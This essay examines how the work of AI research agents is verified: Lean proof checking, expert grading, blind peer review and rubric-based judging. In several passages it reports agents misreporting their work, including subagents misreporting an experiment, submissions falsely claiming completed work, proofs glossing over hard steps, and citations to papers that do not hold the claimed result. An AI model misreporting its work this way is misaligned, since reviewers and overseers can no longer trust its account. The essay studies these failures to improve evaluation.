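Few readers could find such faults in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect four kinds of fault from the papers alone, it was right 51% of the time on sets where half the projects were faulty, which is no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. This is a good reason to require authors to submit both, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

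It gives less support for leaving the audit to a model. Even with the logs, the model caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, the model would flag 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones out of 1,000, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. A person would have to check each warning.

### Fresh data

A pattern can appear in one dataset by chance and persist however many times the analysis is rerun on that data. Kosmos's makers therefore checked one of its main discoveries on other datasets too. The discovery was that certain neurons in ageing mouse brains produce less of the enzymes called flippases, and that this may mark the cells for removal. An AI agent tested the claim five times on the original data, and all five runs supported it. All five runs on a separate set of mouse data also supported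 it, as did four of five on human Alzheimer's data.

The runs on the original data show only that the calculation is repeatable. The runs on other datasets are much better evidence, although five runs on one dataset don't count as five confirmations. The makers used their own data-analysis agent for every run and told it which claim to test. A check by an outside analyst who didn't know the expected answer would have been stronger.

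### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can be checked with near certainty if somebody writes it in a formal language, such as the programming language Lean. The author states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The kernel gives the same answer whether the author is a famous mathematician, an amateur or an AI system. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. Checking the proof with several independently written kernels makes it unlikely that a bug would let an invalid proof through.

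On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's model Claude, and no referee could have read it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

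1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof.

Software can do nearly all the work for the last three. It also lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which shows whether the author has assumed the result as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

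People have to check the first ground. Alpöge took his statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it long before his proof existed. Even so, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts an earlier near miss. The zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, has no finite value at the point 1, but Lean assigns it a finite value there anyway. An early formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude that point. If the assigned value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason, and the kernel would have accepted a "disproof" that had nothing to do with the real hypothesis. Mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

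Fukui, a psychiatrist, also describes his own failed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof and suggested writing it in Lean, which exposed a gap. The manuscript relied on certain formulas not being squares of other formulas, but the proof required that their values never be square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of another formula, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

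In the end, Lean accepted a weaker theorem, that no such magic square exists if the missing claim is true. The claim appears as a condition in the theorem, not as an axiom, so the list of axioms doesn't reveal it. Somebody has to read the statement to notice that it isn't the one Fukui set out to prove. As Fukui argues, a statement written by the proof's author deserves more scrutiny than one that others fixed beforehand. Most mathematical papers have no statement agreed in advance, and putting them into Lean still takes a lot of work.

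### First Proof

Experts therefore still have to read most AI-written proofs, and the First Proof project shows how hard that can be. For the February challenge, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) took all ten problems from their own research and kept their solutions encrypted during the week when anyone could attempt the problems. Google DeepMind describes Aletheia's six solutions as the best result.

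The score of six out of ten is unofficial, because the organisers did not grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed them on an online forum and reached an informal consensus about which were correct. Nobody verified how much the AI systems had done alone. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

Even counting the solved problems takes some judgement. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two answers by Aletheia to problem 7, one valid and the other with a well-hidden fatal error. Whether Aletheia solved that problem depends on whether one valid answer out of two is enough. A mathematician who wanted to use the result would also need to know which answer is valid.

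*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in June, for which the organisers changed nearly all of this. They ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. About 30 experts then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and each solution had two or three referees. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning that a solution needed at most minor revisions.

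The referees often found that the systems had worked through the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step. Sometimes a system called that step standard, or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Anyone checking an AI-written proof should probably start with the hardest step and look up whatever it cites.

Results have since improved. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores from a third round, which also used expert referees and ended in October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system, solved nine of ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The problems change each round, so the scores do not measure the rate of improvement, but they are better evidence of correctness than the February figure.

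### Laboratory tests

Claims about the physical world eventually need an experiment, and people can disagree about what the experiment produced. In 2023 the makers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made about forty new materials in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, a method of inferring the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays.

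Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Much of their criticism concerned disorder. Many of A-Lab's targets were crystals in which different metals occupy separate, regular positions. If the metals share those positions at random instead, the product may be a compound chemists already know, and its X-ray pattern can look very similar to the target's.

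A 2026 correction upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). That leaves 36 confirmed compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. The correction also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that predicted the materials. The paper's original title referred to "novel materials", but *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites the paper with "inorganic materials" instead.

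The critics were largely right about novelty, but A-Lab's makers maintain that the robots mostly produced the intended compounds. The correction comes from the makers, so it doesn't independently confirm that claim. A different laboratory could check it by making some of the disputed compounds and examining them with more sensitive methods.

Google's test of Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, had a clearer outcome. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat the fibrosis. He chose two candidates from his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate.

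This is useful evidence about the two drugs, though a result in cells may not carry over to patients. It is poor evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. Five drugs went into the test and two worked. There are ten ways to pick two drugs out of five, and in three of them both drugs come from Co-Scientist's list:

C(3,2) / C(5,2) = 3 / 10

If the two lists had been equally good, chance alone would still have put both successes among the AI's picks 30% of the time. The test was too small to show a difference whatever the result. Even if all three of Co-Scientist's drugs had worked and neither of Peltz's had, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10, still above the 5% researchers commonly require. With four drugs on each side, the probability of such a complete split would fall to 1 in 70. One expert also can't represent all experts, so a fair comparison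 would need several.

### Why ideas outrun the tests

Even a modest comparison like that takes laboratory time, and AI has made ideas much easier to produce without making most experiments easier to run. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how long it takes to learn that an idea is wrong in different fields. Lean can reject a faulty proof within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and then somebody has to interpret the product, as the A-Lab dispute shows.

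Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck and wants governments to pay for more experimental facilities, including automated laboratories. These can be very productive where the work is repetitive. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 nanocrystal syntheses while searching for better recipes. But automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't shorten the time cells take to grow.

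Producing more hypotheses helps a laboratory only if the agent, or a person, can tell which ones are more likely to be true. If 2% of an agent's hypotheses are true and the laboratory can test only 20 a year, picked at random, it will confirm one true hypothesis every two and a half years on average, whether the agent supplies a hundred or ten thousand. The accuracy of the agent's ranking is therefore worth testing separately, for instance by running experiments on some low-ranked hypotheses as well as the top ones.

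Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns that mathematics faces "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. First Proof needed about 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions to ten problems, and no field has enough specialists to do that for every AI-written paper.

When a laboratory can test only a few of many hypotheses, selective reporting also becomes more tempting, because the laboratory can publish the successes and leave the rest unreported. Bisht and colleagues propose a central register where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis. The register would not speed up experiments, but it would preserve the full number of attempts behind a reported success.

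## Submitting the work to blind peer review

In blind peer review, researchers assess a paper without knowing who or what wrote it. Developers can test an AI research agent this way by submitting a paper it wrote to a conference or journal and seeing whether it is accepted. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, call this an "AI scientist Turing test" and suggest that it may be the fairest test.

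In blind peer review, AI papers face the same reviewers as human papers. The reviewers don't know which papers a machine wrote, so they can't favour or penalise them for it, and the AI's developers don't choose the reviewers. The method also suits open-ended research, where no program can score the answer.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The best-documented test used Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The venue was a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative results. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe how they produced the submissions:

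1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it proposed about twenty ideas. They then asked for more applied ideas and got about twenty more.
2. They chose three of the forty.
3. The system carried out each of the three several times from start to finish, writing a complete manuscript each time.
4. They picked the best manuscript for each idea and submitted it unedited.

The workshop received 43 papers, including these three. Its organisers told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out. The conference's leadership consented, a university ethics board approved the study, and everyone agreed beforehand that the team would withdraw any AI-generated paper that was accepted.

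One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell below the threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful paper had the team not withdrawn it. But they made no formal decision, and Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers skipped the final stage of review, at which they could still have rejected it.

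The bar was fairly low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference, and Lu and colleagues themselves judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) quotes Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, as saying that not all scientists would regard the workshop paper as a peer-reviewed article at all. The result is also old, since the team submitted the papers in early 2025 and the models behind such systems have improved enormously since then.

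At a 70% acceptance rate, an average author submitting three papers would expect about two acceptances. The AI Scientist got one, but three papers are too few to say much about its true success rate. The 95% confidence interval for one success in three runs from about 1% to 91%.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. It found that the penalty made little difference and sometimes did harm. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result, but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty was expected to work and for tests on other kinds of network.

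When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could seriously undermine the results. They also found a caption that misdescribed its graph and a claim that the paper's own figure contradicted. None of these problems appears in either of the two reviews they published.

The published reviews also suggest that the reviewers did not follow the method closely. Yamada and colleagues worried that readers would think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory, when it applied to the representations of the inputs. One reviewer made this mistake and gave the paper a 7. The other gave it a 6 and chose a confidence level that the review form defines as meaning the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

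These reviewers were not unusually careless. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. Reviewers also skip some much easier checks. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at conferences on language processing, including more than 100 accepted at EMNLP 2025 alone. Acceptance therefore doesn't replace tracing the numbers and rerunning the code.

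### Zochi and the main conference

A second company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had passed a much more selective review, producing a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted for its main 2025 conference. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, or about one in five. According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%.

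Intology says that Zochi passed "independently", but people chose the general research area, made the figures, fixed the formatting and minor writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers.

Making figures probably didn't decide the outcome, but the other help might have. Checking the code can stop a faulty paper from reaching reviewers, and a good reply can persuade a doubtful reviewer to raise a score. An ICLR workshop had also reviewed an earlier version of the work. Intology says Zochi itself made the later improvements, but does not say whether the workshop reviews guided them.

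A year later, the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) stated that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard for a main conference. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, is not neutral, because one of its faculty members helped create the AI Scientist. Still, its statement and Intology's can both be true if "AI-generated" excludes papers that had as much human help as Zochi's did.

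### Two committees, one paper

If an AI system wrote a paper alone and a good conference accepted it, how likely is it that a different set of reviewers would have accepted it too?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its peer review by having two independent committees judge each paper in a random sample of about 10% of submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second and compares the two.

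| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but rerunning the review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Some of this disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues treated a decision as agreement if a committee had marked it as borderline, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16%. But the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers.

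An acceptance is still evidence of quality. In 2021 a paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. But anyone who treats a single acceptance as proof that a paper meets the conference's standard will often be wrong.

Review committees also disagree when the standard is more selective. NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks and special mention. In the 2021 experiment, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. If ACL's reviewers disagree to a similar degree, Zochi's place in the top 8.2% adds less evidence of quality than it appears to.

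Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 papers seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Part of this contrast may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with citations. But if the pattern holds for AI papers, an assessor can learn more from a very low score than from a high one.

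### How many reviewers are enough

Reviewers disagree in other fields too, not only in machine learning. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, which covered 19,443 manuscripts in several disciplines. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between papers that reviewers agreed on, and the rest came from differences between reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, averaged 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

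Averaging several reviewers' scores helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34, the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Reliability rises to 0.72 with five reviewers and 0.84 with ten, but reaching 0.9 takes eighteen because each extra reviewer adds less than the one before.

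The NeurIPS experiments offer a rough check on the formula. If the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, the averages from two separate groups of three should correlate at about 0.61. NeurIPS papers usually had at least three reviewers per committee, and the two committees' scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

The true figures for journals may be lower. Bornmann and colleagues found that larger studies reported less agreement, and in one of their statistical models they estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.23. At that level, ten reviewers together would reach a reliability of only 0.75.

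The formula also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Ten people who read the AI Scientist's paper without opening its code would probably all have missed the overlap in the data, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Reviewers who consult the same AI model could also share its mistakes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 papers, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy allowing limited help. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI anyway. It is encouraging that the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, but sending AI-produced work to the same reviewers as human papers no longer ensures that they judge it without AI help.

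### The denominator problem

Noisy review creates a further difficulty when papers are cheap. Suppose that an AI system writes only weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of n submissions gets in is

1 − 0.9^n

If each weak paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 10% for one submission, 41% for five, and 88% for twenty. A developer with twenty weak papers will therefore probably be able to announce an acceptance. The 10% figure is plausible, since the second NeurIPS committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected. Sachs puts the cost of a paper from the 2024 version of the AI Scientist at as little as $15, so twenty would cost about $300.

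The more papers a system submits, the less one acceptance shows about its quality. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance if it comes from a weak system and a 50% chance if it comes from a strong one. If each system submits one paper, the strong system is five times as likely to get an acceptance, so an acceptance is good evidence of strength. If each submits twenty, the strong system is almost certain to get at least one acceptance and the weak one has an 88% chance, so learning that a paper got in provides almost no evidence of strength. Kirgis and colleagues object to blind review as a test of AI because a developer can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never disclose the rejections.

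Neither company's announcement fits that description exactly. Sakana AI disclosed its two rejections, and Intology says it submitted only one paper. But selection can also happen before submission. Yamada and colleagues don't say how many manuscripts they chose their three from, and they say they wanted to learn whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it could. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that the result showed what people and AI can do together, because people had picked the outputs likely to succeed.

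Lu and colleagues reply that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, though among many others and at a greater total cost. That is a good answer to the charge that people wrote or improved the papers, but it doesn't show how reliable the system is, because a reader still can't tell whether the typical manuscript was nearly as good as the chosen one or useless. The filtering was also substantial, because Lu and colleagues say they checked whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and they list incorrect implementation among the system's common failures.

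Human researchers select their work too, and Yamada and colleagues compare themselves to a professor deciding which students' projects are ready to submit. The comparison is partly fair, but unlike an AI system, a professor's students can't produce another forty ideas and several finished manuscripts within a week.

Reporting the denominator is feasible. Another system, *CodeScientist* (2025), ran hundreds of automated experiments, which returned 19 candidate discoveries. After outside review, code review and attempts at replication, its developers judged six to be at least minimally sound and somewhat new. Six out of 19 is less exciting than a first acceptance, but it gives a potential user a much better idea of what to expect.

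### The cost to reviewers

Each AI-produced paper submitted as a test takes time from reviewers who have little to spare. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number, and needed a programme committee of 28,000. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or other early-career researchers. Twenty AI-produced papers with three reviewers each would require sixty more reviews, each taking perhaps a few hours.

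Consent matters because reviewers volunteer to help other researchers. Sakana AI informed the ICLR leadership in advance and told reviewers that they might be reading AI-generated papers. Intology and Autoscience also sent AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops that year, but a conference spokesperson confirmed that neither had done the same, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Their reviewers were testing a company's product without knowing it, and several academics accused the two companies of using peer review for publicity.

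Having specialists grade the work in depth is a reasonable alternative to blind review, given the noise and cost of the latter. Kirgis and colleagues do this in their shadow evaluations, where researchers who have written an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question. But those graders know that an AI wrote the work, and they may prefer their own approach. Blind review avoids the first problem and reduces the second. Kirgis and colleagues regard the methods as complementary.

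Noise in the reviews does less damage when the aim is to compare two groups of papers. An unlucky choice of reviewers can get one good paper rejected, but this is as likely to happen to a human paper as to an AI one, so the bad luck roughly evens out over many papers. Adding more papers does not correct a bias that affects the groups differently, such as a tendency to overlook shallow experiments when the prose is fluent.

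Cortes and Lawrence also defend disagreement between reviewers more generally. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Reviewers will make mistakes under any system, so some variation between them may keep one kind of paper from being rejected everywhere. That would matter for AI-written work if it turned out to be good in unfamiliar ways.

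### A sounder protocol

A test that deals with most of these problems would go as follows:

1. Obtain consent from the organisers and reviewers, and settle what will happen to any accepted paper.
2. Announce the number of submissions before review begins, along with the number of manuscripts the system produced and the rule for choosing among them. Choosing at random is best.
3. Mix in human papers of similar length and topic as controls, and keep the reviewers from learning which are which.
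4. Assign extra reviewers, and the same number to every paper in the test.
5. Publish every score and decision, including the rejections.
6. Check the code and data of all the papers, whatever the reviewers decided.

The controls show how strict these reviewers were, which a published acceptance rate can't. They also show how often human papers fail the check in step 6. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a 57% overlap between training and test data is a typical machine error or something workshops regularly accept in human papers.

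The main difficulty is getting enough papers. Suppose the test has twenty AI papers and twenty human ones, and reviewers accept seven of the AI papers and fourteen of the human ones. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Comparing average scores would help, because accept-or-reject decisions don't distinguish a paper that barely failed from one that was hopeless.

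Sakana AI settled on submitting three AI papers to the ICLR workshop after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening reviewers. Twenty would have made up almost a third of the queue. But three papers are too few to show much about reliability. Developers could get a larger sample by submitting a few papers to each of several workshops and announcing the full plan in advance, so that all the results count together.

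Using five reviewers per paper instead of three would raise the reliability of each average score from about 0.61 to 0.72. With twenty AI papers and twenty controls that the workshops would have reviewed anyway, this would require 140 additional reviews, five for each AI paper and two more for each control. The developer should probably pay for them through the organisers, at the same rate for every paper, so that the payment doesn't reveal which papers the AI wrote.

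## Having specialists grade the work in depth

Someone who has worked on a question for months can judge a paper about it in more depth than most conference reviewers can. They can assess, for example, whether the experiments could have answered the question and whether the method is new. Two studies from 2026 use this expertise. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers graded an AI agent's attempt to answer the same question as their own unpublished paper. In the other study, scientists set out in advance the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and an AI model checked each submission against them.

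### Shadowing two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not have looked up the findings or learned them in training.

The Personas paper, by a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether one can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The TabPFN paper, from a team at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from its examples. The problem is to build an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the differences are harmless.

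The evaluation had four steps:

1. The original authors wrote out the research question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped to set the budget.
2. Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, running in OpenClaw, which is software that lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents.
3. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. It could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.
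4. The original authors graded the result as they would a conference submission.

People intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
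| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, objected most to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed that those signals don't work but called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own alarm also resembled two published methods, and it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

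David Africa, who reviewed the Personas attempt, thought the agent had picked its five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand, without a good reason. The main measurement was also potentially circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. The model could score well just by repeating the vocabulary.

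Despite their criticisms, both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and by their ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. Both also said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the Personas agent found, surprisingly, that training on only the style of such answers did not. Africa called this significant, but suspected that the agent's small, hand-written datasets had contributed to the lack of bad behaviour.

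### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failings:

1. The agents misjudged what would count as publishable. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they answered it by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
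3. They did not backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent.
5. They lost track of instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

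These diagnoses involve some interpretation. According to an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs but still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck in their first view of the problem. The distinction matters to a developer, because an agent that gets stuck might benefit from starting again with no memory of its failures. The agents could have started again by giving the question to a new subagent, but they rarely did.

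Faulty software might also have caused the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run, and the agent lost some of what it had learned each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent managed its resources badly in a different way. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It used a real dataset instead of relying on artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, although it covered only one of the two questions.

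### What the collaborators predicted

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy estimated the chance that the original authors would give a paper at least a weak accept. The median estimate was 30%. Two collaborators put the chance at 10% or less, and one put it at 95%.

Someone who gave each paper an independent 30% chance of acceptance would have seen a 49% chance that both would be rejected (0.7 × 0.7), so the rejections were not very surprising. The most optimistic respondent, who gave each paper a 95% chance, had good reason to reconsider, because the same calculation gives only a 0.25% chance of two rejections.

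The collaborators were less accurate about how the agents would fail.

| Prediction | Respondents who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Yes, such as experiments that were too small |
| A loop of errors that the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 | No, apart from the OpenClaw bug |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | Reviewers of the logs found no significant case |
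| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers were too long |
| Misreporting of an experiment | 4 of 11 | Subagents did this, but the main agent caught it |

Collecting predictions takes almost no effort and protects against hindsight bias. Without them, a reader might assume everyone already knew that agents could handle the engineering, when most of these experts had expected the agents to get stuck on it.

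### Objections to the shadow evaluation

Two papers are a very small sample. A system that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The grades are more informative than a count of failures, since a 1 and a 2 on a six-point scale mean that both papers fell well short of acceptable. But both questions required original empirical work in machine learning, and the agents might have done better on a modest extension of an existing method.

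The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In an aside marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa complained that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which sounds like a preference for one's own approach. But most of the other criticisms don't depend on such a preference. Anyone can check whether a method matches published work or whether a conclusion follows from six failed attempts. The agents' reviewing subagent, which never saw the original papers, raised many of the same problems, although it usually returned only a weak reject. Africa also gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality, which would be odd if hostility to a rival approach had caused the low overall score.

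The graders also co-authored the evaluation, whose core team discloses its scepticism about runaway AI progress. A control would help more than disclosure to show how much either fact affected the grades. A human researcher new to the question could attempt it with the same budget, and outside specialists could grade both attempts without knowing which was which. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many capable people would also have scored 1 or 2 after six days.

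Another objection is that the agents had to submit a paper. A human researcher whose early ideas had all failed might drop the project or ask for another month. The TabPFN agent instead wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to build was impossible. Future evaluations could let the agent report that it has no publishable result and record that outcome separately from a bad paper. An agent that can recognize its own failures is much more useful to a laboratory. Still, the lack of this option doesn't explain why the TabPFN agent stopped looking for new approaches on the first day.

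### Conditions written in advance

The other design replaces the reviewer's overall verdict with a rubric. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 directions in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. As far as they knew, nobody had published on any of them.

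Some directions have a clear target, such as reconstructing functions from fewer measurements than two existing methods need. About half are exploratory. For example, one is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent has to work out which experiment would show that.

To create the rubrics, each scientist first described the direction in two or three sentences and said what would count as success. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a detailed task and a draft rubric. The scientists then edited the drafts line by line, making 112 changes. One change corrected an error about what a figure in the original paper showed, which a person outside the field would probably have missed.

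Nine AI agents then attempted all 15 tasks, producing 135 submissions. They received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition in the rubric, so they could not fail because of a hidden requirement. They had no time limit, and Lee and colleagues restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it judged its work complete. Each submission consisted of a paper, the code behind it and the logs, and it had to pass three gates:

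1. Integrity: the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims, and its numbers match the logs.
2. Completeness: the submission includes everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the final tests and records of failed attempts.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered every rubric question four times. A condition counted as met only if the judge found it met at least three of those times. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine contestants, which is one reason to test automated judges separately.

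Under strict grading, a submission passes a gate only if it meets all of the gate's conditions. Under the looser grading, it passes if it meets at least 90% of them. Lee and colleagues call a submission valid only if it passes all three gates under strict grading.

None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity gate. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only three agents passed the integrity gate: GPT-6 Astra in 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol in six, and Claude Opus 5.5 in four.

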